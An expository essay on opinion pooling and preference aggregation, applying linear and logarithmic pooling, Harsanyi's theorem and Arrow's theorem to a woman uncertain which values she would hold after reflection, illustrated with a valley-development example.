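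*Linear pooling* takes a weighted arithmetic average. If procedure *i* gives self S the probability Pᵢ(S) and has weight wᵢ, where the weights are not negative and sum to 1, the pooled probability is

P(S) = w₁P₁(S) + w₂P₂(S) + … + wₙPₙ(S)

*Logarithmic pooling*, also called geometric pooling, multiplies instead:

P(S) = c × P₁(S)^w₁ × P₂(S)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(S)^wₙ

The constant *c* rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With two procedures and equal weights, we take the square root of the product of each self's two probabilities, which gives √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 for self A, √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3 for self B and √(0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.424 for self C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.924, gives the pooled probabilities.

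Suppose the woman then discovers that every run ending in self C relied on a false report about how many visitors a clinic would bring. Ideally she would redo those runs without the report. If she can't, she can rule out self C and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

| Distribution | Self A | Self B | Self C | Self A after ruling out C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion procedure | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.571 |
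| Solitary procedure | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.455 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.216 | 0.325 | 0.459 | 0.4 |

The last column shows the pools if she pools first and rules out self C afterward. If she instead rules out self C in each distribution and then pools, the linear pool gives self A the average of 0.571 and 0.25, which is 0.411 rather than 0.455. The logarithmic pool gives self A 0.4 in either order, as in the valley example.

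The order in which she pools and learns can change her decision. At k = 0.7, averaging favors q if she pools first, since the threshold for k is then 0.6. If she learns first, the threshold is about 0.72, so averaging favors r.

The logarithmic pool is stable because it takes the geometric average of the odds. The discussion procedure makes the odds of self A against self B 4 to 3, and the solitary procedure makes them 1 to 3. The geometric average of 4/3 and 1/3 is 2/3, which gives self A a probability of 0.4 once self C is ruled out. Ruling out self C doesn't change the odds between the other two selves, so she gets the same result whether she does it before or after pooling. The logarithms of odds, called *log-odds*, measure the strength of evidence, and the logarithmic pool averages them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore describes the pool for a yes-or-no question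 as the view of an imaginary expert whose evidence was as strong as the average of everyone's.

### Learning before or after pooling

A pooling rule is *externally Bayesian* if it gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. The evidence need not rule anything out. It can be described by a likelihood L(S), the probability of seeing that evidence if S is the right self. Updating multiplies each probability by L(S) and rescales. For two procedures, updating and then pooling logarithmically gives something proportional to

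(P₁L)^w₁ × (P₂L)^w₂ = P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × L^(w₁ + w₂)

Since the weights sum to 1, the last factor is L, and the right-hand side is the result of pooling first and updating afterward. *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (Wagner 2010) connects the property to Jeffrey conditioning, a method of learning from evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain.

In their survey, Dietrich and List defend this property partly because people could otherwise manipulate the result by choosing when to disclose information. For example, a friend who wanted the valley to stay wild could keep quiet about the false report until the woman had pooled her probabilities linearly. Self A would then get 0.455 instead of 0.411.

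But there is a good argument that the order of pooling and updating should matter if the weights stay fixed. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday. When they learn that she did, Daniel's track record improves relative to Fang's, because he had thought it likely. It seems natural to give him more weight from then on, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

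A theorem by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gives the size of the adjustment that makes linear pooling consistent. Each new weight has to be proportional to the old weight times the probability previously given to what turned out to be true. The discussion procedure gave "not self C" a probability of 0.7, and the solitary procedure gave it 0.4. The discussion procedure's weight should therefore rise from 0.5 to

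(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.636

With weights of 0.636 and 0.364, learning first also gives self A 0.455.

If the woman thinks that one of the procedures is the right one but is unsure which, I think this argument is decisive. Her weights are then probabilities, the linear pool follows from ordinary probability theory, and 0.411 comes from not updating the weights. The same is true if a coin toss will determine which procedure she goes through. But the weights could instead represent how much influence each procedure should have, with neither being the right one. Finding out about self C then needn't change the weights, and it would be odd if the result depended on when she found out.

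Dietrich (2019) argues more strongly against averaging in *A theory of Bayesian groups*. He treats a group as an agent that must revise its own beliefs by Bayes' rule, as a person would. He distinguishes six versions of this requirement, which differ in who learns the information and whether it corresponds to an event the group already assigns a probability. Standard averaging fails all six, and each requires some form of geometric averaging. This is a strong case for geometric averaging in groups that must act as one agent with fixed pooling weights. But the woman is already one agent, and she can keep track of how much she trusts each procedure.

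### What singles out each formula

The best-known theorem about linear pooling uses a condition called *eventwise independence*, which requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the probabilities that the individual distributions give to that event. An event here can be a single reflected self or a group of them, such as "self A or self C". János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that if there are at least three possible endpoints, linear pooling rules are the only ones that satisfy this condition and preserve unanimity. Preserving unanimity means that if all the individual distributions are identical, the pooled distribution matches them.

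Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a proof whose main step is short. Let X be the list of probabilities that the procedures give self A, and Y the list they give self B. Self C gets the rest. Now transfer all of self A's probability to self B. Self C's probabilities haven't changed, so its pooled probability can't change either. Self A now has a pooled probability of zero. The pooled probabilities must still sum to 1, so self B gains exactly what self A lost. Writing f for the function that turns each self's list into a pooled probability, we get

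f_B(X + Y) = f_A(X) + f_B(Y)

If Y is zero, this becomes f_B(X) = f_A(X), so the same function applies to both selves and is additive. An additive function that is never negative must be a weighted sum of the procedures' probabilities, with fixed weights, which is linear pooling.

The argument requires a third self that can be held constant. With only two selves, self A's probability determines self B's, so many other rules also qualify, including logarithmic pooling.

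The theorem also rules out giving a procedure more weight on some selves than on others. Suppose the woman gives the discussion procedure a weight of 0.8 on self A, 0.5 on self B and 0.2 on self C, because she thinks solitary study is a better guide to solitude. The pooled probabilities would be 0.34, 0.3 and 0.54, which sum to 1.18 rather than 1.

McConway showed that eventwise independence is equivalent to requiring that the pooled probability of an event stay the same when other events are added to or removed from the list. For endpoint distributions, this means that how the woman groups her other selves can affect logarithmic pooling but not linear pooling. Both procedures give self B a probability of 0.3, but the logarithmic pool gives it 0.325 when selves A and C are listed separately. If she first merges A and C into "not B", both procedures give that group 0.7, and the logarithmic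 pool gives self B 0.3.

Elkin and Pettigrew have a similar example with weather forecasts. Two people agree that there is a 0.5 chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. Logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes puts the probability of no rain at about 0.52, while pooling over just rain and no rain puts it at 0.5. This seems a serious drawback for endpoint distributions, since there is no neutral way to group the runs. The woman could avoid it by fixing the groups before she looks at the probabilities, but she would still have to defend her choice of groups.

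The theorems that support logarithmic pooling are less simple because they need extra conditions. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that logarithmic pooling is the only externally Bayesian formula under certain regularity conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, characterized all the externally Bayesian rules. Some of these use weights that vary systematically with the distributions, so external Bayesianity and unanimity alone don't single out the standard formula. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) shows that adding symmetry, continuity and nondegeneracy to those two conditions singles out weighted logarithmic pools. In their survey, Dietrich and List call the extra conditions in the earlier theorems technical and "arguably not independently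 compelling".

### Conditions that only a dictator satisfies

A pooling rule is *dictatorial* if it always adopts the distribution from one particular procedure, whatever the others give. Such a rule makes pooling pointless, but for several attractive pairs of conditions, only dictatorial rules satisfy both.

One pair of conflicting properties is eventwise independence and external Bayesianity. If there are at least three endpoints and the rule preserves unanimity, eventwise independence makes it linear. As Elkin and Pettigrew explain, the statistician Albert Madansky showed in 1964 that a linear rule is externally Bayesian for all distributions only if it is dictatorial. So under these conditions, only a dictatorial rule can combine the main advantages of linear and logarithmic pooling.

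Another pair is eventwise independence and the preservation of probabilistic independence. Two events are independent if learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose reflection will settle whether the woman values wilderness and whether she becomes a vegetarian. The discussion procedure gives each outcome a probability of 0.8, the solitary procedure gives each 0.2, and both treat the outcomes as independent. The probability of both outcomes together is therefore 0.64 under the discussion procedure and 0.04 under the solitary one. Linear pooling gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 but gives both together 0.34, when independence would require 0.25.

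Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, prove that this is unavoidable with three or more endpoints. They assume eventwise independence for single endpoints, and that an endpoint has a pooled probability of zero if everyone gives it zero. These conditions make the rule linear. They then consider a person with weight *w* who gives three endpoints the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2, while everyone else gives them 1/2, 1/2 and 0. All of them treat "first or second" and "second or third" as independent. The pool does so only if

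(1 − w/2)(1/2 + w/2) = 1/2

This holds only when w is 0 or 1. Since somebody must have a positive weight, that person has all of it.

Lehrer and Wagner respond by dropping the requirement that pooling preserve independence. People who assign chances to racehorses may find that "a or b wins" is independent of "b or c wins", but this is usually an accident of the numbers, and they have no reason to want the pool to preserve it. The vegetarian case gives an even better reason to drop the requirement if the woman is unsure which procedure is right. Learning that she would come to value wilderness would then be evidence for the discussion procedure, and so would make it more likely that she would also become a vegetarian. The pooled distribution should include this correlation. Logarithmic pooling preserves independence in this small example, but Dietrich and List's survey notes that it doesn't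 do so in general.

*The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) shows that only dictatorial rules both preserve unanimity and are immune to strategic misreporting, unless the only question is whether a single proposition is true. The people who run reflection procedures may have motives to misreport the results. For example, someone who ran the solitary procedure, believed its figure of 0.1 for self A and thought the linear pool's 0.25 was too high could lower the pool to 0.2 by reporting 0. The best protection is probably to publish how the runs were done and let other people repeat them.

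Wagner's lecture also covers the case where all the probabilities, including the pooled ones, must come from a suitable finite set, such as whole hundredths. Eventwise independence and the preservation of zeros then again leave only dictatorial rules. This result doesn't constrain the woman, because she doesn't have to round the pooled probabilities. Estimates from a hundred runs are always whole hundredths, but she can average 0.41 and 0.38 to get 0.395.

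### Zeros and vetoes

If one procedure gives a self a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool does too, because any product that includes zero is zero. Suppose the solitary procedure had given selves A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The discussion procedure gives self A 0.4, so the linear pool would still give it 0.2, but the logarithmic pool would give it 0. If every self had a zero from one procedure or the other, the logarithmic pool would be undefined.

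*Information from coincidences* (2026) describes the logarithmic pool in a way that helps explain this. It is the distribution *p* with the smallest weighted average divergence from the inputs, where the divergence from pᵢ is

D(p‖pᵢ) = Σ p(S) × ln(p(S) / pᵢ(S))

If p gives any probability to a self that pᵢ rules out, this is infinite, so the minimum has to respect every zero.

Zeros are a practical problem because they can occur by chance. A self with a 2% chance of appearing in each run will be missing from 100 independent runs about 13% of the time. The woman could add one to each self's count before working out the shares, so that no share is exactly zero. However, the logarithmic pool is also very sensitive to differences between small probabilities, even ones that 100 runs can't distinguish, such as 0.01 and 0.0001. Suppose selves A and B are the only possibilities and the discussion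 procedure puts self A's probability at 0.4. Lowering the solitary procedure's figure for self A from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the logarithmic pool from about 0.076 to 0.008, while the linear pool only falls from 0.205 to 0.200.

In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) argue that the veto can be an advantage. They note that people usually consider it a major defect, and quote the remark in Genest and Zidek's 1986 review, *Combining Probability Distributions*, that zeros "constitute vetos". In Baccelli and Stewart's model, everyone starts with the same probabilities, and each person then learns something true that rules out some possibilities. Suppose two people begin by giving selves A, B and C a third each. One learns that self C is wrong and moves to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The other learns that self A is wrong and moves to 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Together they know that self B is right,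 and the logarithmic pool gives it a probability of 1. The linear pool gives it only 1/2 and leaves 1/4 on each of the other two. Baccelli and Stewart prove that, under certain assumptions, logarithmic (geometric) pooling is the only method that always combines such information correctly.

The defense works when a zero represents knowledge, but a reflection procedure can also produce a zero for weaker reasons. For example, a month-long procedure may never reach a view that takes twenty years to form, but this doesn't show that the view is mistaken. The woman should therefore check why a self is missing from a procedure's results before she lets that procedure veto it.

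### Separate evidence and open disagreement

Under both formulas, agreement also doesn't make the pool more confident than its inputs. This is reasonable if the inputs rest on the same information, but not if they rest on separate evidence. Dietrich and List's survey gives the example of climate experts who each start with a much lower probability for an event and raise it to 0.9 because of private information. Together, they have better evidence than any of them has alone, so the group's probability should be above 0.9. *Multiplicative pooling* achieves this by multiplying the probabilities without averaging them, and correcting for any shared background information. If two experts both started at 0.5 and are now at 0.9, the result is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

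Suppose the woman ruled out self C, started from even odds, and treated her two procedures as separate evidence in this way. The odds of self A against self B would be 4/3 × 1/3, or 4 to 9, which gives self A a probability of about 0.31. But this would count much of the evidence twice, because the two procedures are no more independent than her separate paths of reflection.

She could also keep a range of probabilities instead of producing a single distribution. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss this approach, called *imprecise* pooling, and find that it can satisfy more of the standard conditions than linear or logarithmic pooling can. After ruling out self C, the woman would say only that self A's probability is between 0.25 and 0.571. Averaging then favors q throughout the range if the exchange rate k is above 1.5, and r throughout if k is below 0.375. If k is in between, she can't decide without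 saying more about how much weight each procedure deserves.

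## The case for a weighted sum

The averages so far multiply each self's utility by its probability and add the results. If the woman is sure of her probabilities, she still needs a reason to add. She could instead multiply the selves' utilities together, or pay most attention to whichever self would do worse. The best-known argument for adding comes from welfare economics, which studies how to combine the preferences of different people.

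### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about a society whose members all have preferences over the same gambles. With reflected selves in place of citizens, its conditions are:

- Each self's preferences over gambles obey expected utility theory, so each self has a utility function.
- The combined ranking, which is meant to guide the woman's choice, also obeys expected utility theory.
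- The Pareto condition holds for gambles as well as for certain outcomes. If every self is indifferent between two gambles, so is the combined ranking. If every self considers one gamble at least as good as another, and some self considers it better, the combined ranking places it higher.

When all of these hold, a weighted sum of the selves' utilities represents the combined ranking:

U = a × u_A + b × u_B + c

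The constant *c* only shifts the zero point, so it never affects a choice.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Harsanyi used only the part of the Pareto condition that concerns indifference. That part is enough to make the combined utility a weighted sum, but it allows negative weights. For example, a woman who wanted the opposite of whatever self A wanted would still be indifferent whenever both selves were. Mongin (1994) shows in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that no weight can be negative if the combined ranking must agree with every unanimous judgment that one gamble is at least as good as another. The full condition above makes every weight positive.

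### Why the sum is linear

The proof has three steps.

1. *The combined utility depends only on the list of the selves' utilities.* If two gambles have the same expected utility for self A and the same for self B, both selves are indifferent between them. By the Pareto condition, the combined ranking is indifferent too. The combined utility is therefore some function W(u_A, u_B), and nothing else about the gamble matters.
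2. *The function respects mixtures.* A coin toss between two options has an expected utility, for each self, halfway between those of the options. Because the combined ranking also obeys expected utility theory, its utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for the two options. The same holds for any other odds.
3. *Such a function can't curve.* If the value of W at every mixture lies exactly where a straight line between the two ends would put it, the graph of W is flat. A flat graph is the graph of a weighted sum plus a constant.

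The valley example is small enough to check directly. Compare a coin toss between p and r with a coin toss between q and s. In both, the valley has an even chance of staying wild, so self A has an expected utility of 0.5. Self B gets either a large hospital or nothing from the first toss, and a clinic for certain from the second, which is also worth 0.5 either way. Both selves are indifferent, so the combined ranking must be indifferent as well:

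½U(p) + ½U(r) = ½U(q) + ½U(s)

Rearranging gives

U(q) − U(p) = U(r) − U(s)

Each side is the value of improving health care by half a unit of self B's utility, with the valley wild on the left and not wild on the right. The improvement therefore has the same value in both cases, which we can call b/2. If we let *a* be the value of keeping the valley wild, U(q) − U(s), and choose the zero point so that U(s) = b/2, then U(p) = a, U(q) = a + b/2 and U(r) = b. These are the weighted sums of the numbers in the original table.

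This argument depends on the gambles. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) compares the theorem with related results that go back to the economist Gérard Debreu. Those results allow an increasing function to distort the utilities. If all the utilities represent preferences over gambles, that function has to be a straight line.

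### A version with different foundations

The standard theory requires some gambles that are impossible. For example, to include fine weather tomorrow in a gamble, a person has to imagine that a coin toss decides the weather. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) tested the theorem in a theory that avoids such gambles. In this theory, developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, people rank propositions such as "the valley gets a hospital". They combine propositions with "or" and keep the probabilities they already assign to them. The utility of "the valley gets a hospital or a clinic" is the average of the utilities of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is if one of them happens.

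Broome proves that the combined utility is still a sum, but his proof needs strong assumptions. One is that utilities have no upper or lower limit, which isn't true of self A, who can imagine nothing better than a wild valley. Broome needs these assumptions to force everyone to agree about probabilities. If the selves already agree, it is enough that each cares about something the others are indifferent to. Self A and self B easily meet this condition if they disagree only about values. Selves with different beliefs are much harder to combine, and the impossibility results make this difficulty precise.

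Broome also considers a way to escape the theorem. Preferences over gambles depend on beliefs as well as wants, so some economists would apply the Pareto condition only to final outcomes. The woman would then have to respect her selves' unanimous rankings of final outcomes but not of gambles, and she could use many formulas other than a weighted sum.

But almost nothing is a final outcome. Broome's example is a refreshing swim with friends, which might lead to a cramp, which might lead to drowning. Similarly, a hospital in the valley might never attract enough doctors, so self B's preference for r is already a preference for a gamble. Broome calls this objection strong but not conclusive, because a complete description of how the world goes might count as a final outcome. But the woman will never choose between complete descriptions of the world, so a condition limited to them would help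 her little.

### Probability and unit

In the valley example, q beats r exactly when a + 0.5b is greater than b, that is, when a is more than half of b. The theorem guarantees that two such weights exist, but it doesn't determine them or connect them with probabilities. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) describe them as "just abstract coefficients" in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*. A woman with weights of 0.9 on self A and 0.1 on self B would satisfy every condition, although self B is the more likely result of her reflection.

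Under averaging, each weight is a probability multiplied by a unit. In self B's units, self A's weight is 0.4k and self B's is 0.6, so q wins when k is above 0.75, as before. The probability of 0.4 alone doesn't determine whether q wins. Even if self A's probability were only 0.01, q would win for any k above 49.5.

The woman's preferences can reveal only the product of probability and unit. Consider three women who face the same four options:

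| Probability of self A | Exchange rate k | Self A's weight divided by self B's | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 | q |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.67 | q |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.67 | q |

They will rank every gamble over the options the same way, so someone who watched them choose could never tell which of them thinks that self A is unlikely but has a lot at stake.

Offering the three women evidence would not tell them apart. Suppose a test points to the right self nine times out of ten. If it points to self A, each woman multiplies self A's probability by 0.9 and self B's by 0.1, so the ratio of A's weight to B's rises from 0.67 to 6 for all three. If it points to self B, the ratio falls to 0.074 for all three. They all choose q after the first result and r after the second, and they would accept the same delay to take the test.

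Bets on the test don't reveal the women's probabilities either. The woman who gives self A a probability of 0.1 expects the test to point to self A 18% of the time, while the woman who gives it 0.4 expects this 42% of the time. But the value of winning money also depends on which self is right, and is measured in that self's units. We could infer the women's probabilities from their bets only by assuming that a dollar matters equally to both selves, which already puts the selves on a common scale.

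The probability is still meaningful. On the chance reading, the woman can estimate it without looking at her preferences, by counting how often runs of the reflection procedure end at each set of values. She then has to find k separately, either by a rule for rescaling utilities or by comparing the two sets of values directly.

The same gap appears in applied economics. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), economists who evaluate policies usually estimate how utility functions vary across a population and use the average as the planner's utility function. The theorem permits this, but it can't justify giving each person's function equal weight unless the scale of the functions is meaningful. The paper proposes averaging people's *choices* instead. For the woman, this would mean choosing q with probability 0.4 and r with probability 0.6. She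 wouldn't need an exchange rate, but she would ignore how much each self has at stake.

In another of Harsanyi's theorems, about an impartial observer, the weights are probabilities. The observer has a certain chance of becoming each member of society and taking on that person's values. This closely matches the chance reading, as Dietrich and Jabarian's comparison shows. But the observer must have preferences between pairs of an outcome and an identity. The woman would have to say, for example, whether she would rather be self A with a wild valley or self B with a hospital. Those preferences would determine k, so the theorem connects weights with probabilities only for someone who can already make such comparisons between selves.

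### How the functions are written

Software that makes decisions for a user often has to work with a probability distribution over what the user might want. An obvious method is to calculate each option's expected utility under each possible utility function, then average the results, weighted by each function's probability. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) shows that the resulting decisions depend on how each function is scaled.

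In the valley table, q averages 0.7 and r averages 0.6, so a program that uses the numbers as given chooses q. Doubling every number in self B's column changes none of self B's preferences, but it raises q's average to 1.0 and r's to 1.2, so the program chooses r. Changing a zero point doesn't affect the choice. If someone adds 10 to every number in self A's column, every option's average rises by 4.

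Boutilier uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when such averages support sensible decisions, and what this means for programs that learn preferences by asking questions. One sufficient condition is that there are two reference outcomes whose difference matters equally under every possible utility function. Setting that difference to 1 in each function puts them all in the same units, and doubling the values in just one function would then break the rule.

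Agreement between the functions about which outcomes are best and worst isn't enough to determine k. Both of the woman's selves would rank a wild valley with a large hospital in town highest and a ruined valley without health care lowest. Setting these to 1 and 0 for both selves would give k = 1, but the difference between the two outcomes might matter far more to one self than to the other.

Sen raised a similar complaint about Harsanyi's theorem, which starts from one particular set of utility functions. He wanted an argument for utilitarianism in which the weights don't depend on the utility functions. Mongin met this demand with a version that applies a single set of weights to every possible set of utility functions. But when the weights are fixed, doubling the numbers in self B's column doubles self B's influence. Someone who uses Mongin's version must therefore believe that the size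 of the numbers is meaningful before they are weighted.

### What the numbers measure

Sen and the economist John Weymark also doubt that the sum measures anything of moral importance. A self's utilities describe its choices among gambles, and may not match how good it considers each outcome. Self B is indifferent between a clinic and an even chance of the hospital, so the clinic has a utility of 0.5. But B might think the clinic does only a quarter as much good as the hospital, and still be indifferent because it dislikes risk. If the woman added up amounts of good, q would average 0.4k + 0.15 and would exceed r only when k is above 1.125, so at k = 1 she would choose r instead of q.

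The most detailed defense of Harsanyi on this point is Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves calls the criticism "a semantic storm in a teacup" and argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was no fact about whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi was free to make the word precise by using preferences over gambles, and he wasn't confusing his quantity with a different one that his critics had in mind.

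Such replies haven't persuaded all the critics. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but argues that their proposal still falls short. But the wide acceptance of Sen's critique isn't strong evidence for it, because, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) observe, economists who would have rejected utilitarianism anyway tended to endorse the critique without examining it further.

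The meaning of "well-being" matters less for the woman, because she wants a guide to choice that respects her selves' preferences. A utility of 0.25 for the clinic would misrepresent self B, because it would lead her to swap the clinic for a three-in-ten chance of the hospital, which self B would refuse. The doubt is more serious when she has to choose k. If she asks how much losing the wilderness would matter to self A compared with how much losing the hospital would matter to self B, she is asking about importance, and her selves' attitudes to gambles may be a poor guide to that.

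Greaves also agrees with the critics that the theorem supports only a weighted sum of well-being, because separate rankings have no common unit.

### Caution about values

A plain average also ignores caution about which values are right. Dietrich and Jabarian imagine a person who gives equal credence to two valuations of outcomes. Both valuations are risk-averse, so an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth only 1 on each, although its average is 2. The person compares two options. One leads for sure to a single outcome, worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. The other is a coin toss between two outcomes, worth 4 and 0 on both valuations.

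Either way, the person has an even chance of ending up with a value of 4 or 0. Dietrich and Jabarian work out four methods of averaging, which differ in where they apply the valuations' caution:

| Where the method applies caution | Certain outcome of disputed value | Coin toss between agreed values |
|---|---|---|
| To uncertainty about outcomes only (plain averaging) | 2 | 1 |
| Nowhere | 2 | 2 |
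| To both kinds of uncertainty | 1 | 1 |
| To uncertainty about values only | 1 | 2 |

Plain averaging seems inconsistent here because it is cautious about the coin but not about the values, even though the person is certain that caution is correct. In the 2018 version of *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defended applying caution to both, because this follows the person's own beliefs about risk instead of imposing an attitude from outside. In the 2021 version, they leave the choice among the methods open.

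Caution could easily change the woman's decision. Suppose that k is 0.6 and she takes the square root of each self's utility, measured in self B's units, before averaging, which makes low values count for more. Option q then scores 0.73 and r scores 0.6, so she chooses q, although the plain average favors r. The threshold for k falls from 0.75 to about 0.19. She also needs more information, because the square root makes sense only if the two selves' zero points match as well as their units.

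But this kind of caution conflicts with the theorem's conditions. If the woman scores gambles by averaging the scores of their outcomes, the coin toss between q and s scores 0.58 and the one between p and r scores 0.45, even though both selves are indifferent between the two tosses. For health care, the tosses differ only in that one guarantees a clinic and the other offers an even chance of a hospital. The woman would be more cautious about health care than self B, the only self who cares about it.

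She could avoid this by taking the square root of each self's *expected* utility, which would satisfy the Pareto condition. Then a coin toss between p and r would score 0.64, higher than either p (0.31) or r (0.6). She would rather toss the coin than have either result, and however it landed, she would have a reason to toss it again.

Some people would accept that consequence because the toss gives each self a fair chance. Since the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, critics of Harsanyi have questioned whether an overall ranking of what is good for different people must obey expected utility theory. Fairness is a good reason to toss a coin between two people who want the last place in a lifeboat. It seems a weaker reason when the woman will become at most one of the selves, and neither can complain of having lost the toss.

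The four methods belong to a larger family of ways to average. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the methods in this family give the same result if and only if the person is certain that a gamble's value is the expected value of its outcomes. Each reflected self's utility function has this property by construction. The case for extra caution therefore depends on Sen's distinction between utility and value, and Dietrich and Jabarian openly side with Sen. Someone who rejects the distinction can reply that a self's utilities already include all the caution that self considers right.

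Weaker conditions don't easily allow caution either. The philosopher Richard Bradley finds that even conditions compatible with all the main theories of rationality require an impartial observer to be neutral toward uncertainty.

### Doing without expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) show in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* that much of the theorem holds without expected utility theory, which makes the theorem more convincing. They start with a single ranking of the prospects an individual might face, which needn't obey any of the main axioms of that theory. It can leave some prospects unranked, treat some goods as infinitely better than others, or give extra weight to bad results. Three conditions, related to Pareto and impartiality, then determine a unique ranking for society.

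To apply this to the woman, we could replace the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 with ten equally likely selves, four like self A and six like self B. But the single ranking has to cover all ten. It must rank self A's situation with a wild valley against self B's situation with a hospital, so it contains the exchange rate from the start. McCarthy and colleagues explicitly assume such comparisons. Their 2019 companion theorem doesn't need them, but it drops fewer of the axioms.

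The Pareto condition also tends to lead back to expected utility. McCarthy and colleagues find that a strong form of it is essentially equivalent to the main axiom of expected utility theory, the condition about mixing two gambles with a third. So a woman who wants to respect her selves' unanimous preferences over all gambles has to use something close to a weighted sum.

She has more freedom to leave some options unranked. Suppose that self B has never settled whether a modest clinic is worth 0.3 or 0.7 of a hospital. The threshold for k is 1.05 on the lower figure and 0.45 on the higher one. If k is above 1.05, q ranks higher on both figures, and if it is below 0.45, r does. In between, the weighted sum doesn't rank q and r, because self B is undecided about the clinic's value. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies how to combine preferences with gaps like this,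 and characterizes rules that can preserve forms of unanimity that earlier work had overlooked. A precise exchange rate between the two selves wouldn't close the gap, because it comes from self B's own values, not from how they compare with self A's.

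## The impossibility results

A weighted sum needs a common scale, and Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the selves agree about how likely each event is. If either the scale or the agreement is missing, theorems from economics show that no rule for combining the selves' preferences has every property the woman might want.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the woman distrusts every exchange rate and decides to use only her selves' rankings of the options. She could compare the options two at a time, and put one above another if the selves who prefer it have more than half of the total probability. With selves A and B, this simply follows self B. With three selves, it can go in a circle. For example, three equally likely selves might rank a wilderness, a hospital and a farm in these orders:

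- wilderness, hospital, farm
- hospital, farm, wilderness
- farm, wilderness, hospital

Of the three selves a person might become on reflection, two prefer the wilderness to the hospital, two prefer the hospital to the farm, and two prefer the farm to the wilderness. Whatever she chooses, selves with two-thirds of the probability would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

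The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked whether any other method would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he imposed, which apply to reflected selves as follows:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works whatever rankings the selves turn out to have. Two selves can rank four options, with ties allowed, in 75 × 75 = 5,625 different combinations.
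- *Ordering:* the result ranks all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never goes in a circle.
- *Pareto condition:* if every self strictly prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking. This is weaker than the version in Harsanyi's theorem.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the combined ranking of two options depends only on how the selves rank those two.
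- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no self whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and more than one self, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

The proof is easiest to follow with two selves. Let us change the valley example slightly. If someone has to build in the valley, self A would now rather have a large hospital than a small clinic. Self B would now rather have the small clinic in the valley than the one in town, because it is closer to the most remote patients. Self A therefore ranks q first, then r, then s, while self B ranks r first, then s, then q. Both prefer r to s, so the combined ranking must too. That leaves two possibilities for q:

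- If q is level with r or above it, then q is above s. Self A gets her way on q and s, although self B disagrees.
- If q is below r, self B gets her way on q and r, although self A disagrees.

Suppose self A gets her way. By independence, she must then win on q and s whenever she prefers q and self B prefers s, whatever they think of the other options. She must also win on other pairs. Suppose self A ranks q first, then s, then p, while self B ranks s above both q and p. The combined ranking puts q above s, because self A wins on that pair, and s above p, because both selves agree. It therefore puts q above p. We assumed nothing about how self B ranks q against p, so self A wins on that pair too, whatever self B thinks. Similar steps show that self A wins on every pair, which makes her a dictator. If self B gets her way at the start, the same reasoning shows that she is the dictator.

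The woman could accept an incomplete ranking, such as the one the unanimity rule gives when it leaves q and r unranked. If she treats unranked options as tied, q ties with r and r ties with p, yet q beats p. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that allow ties like these but keep strict preferences consistent and meet Arrow's other conditions. He showed that every such rule gives some group of selves control and each member a veto. The unanimity rule is the case where the group includes everyone, so giving up a full ranking seems to make few other rules available.

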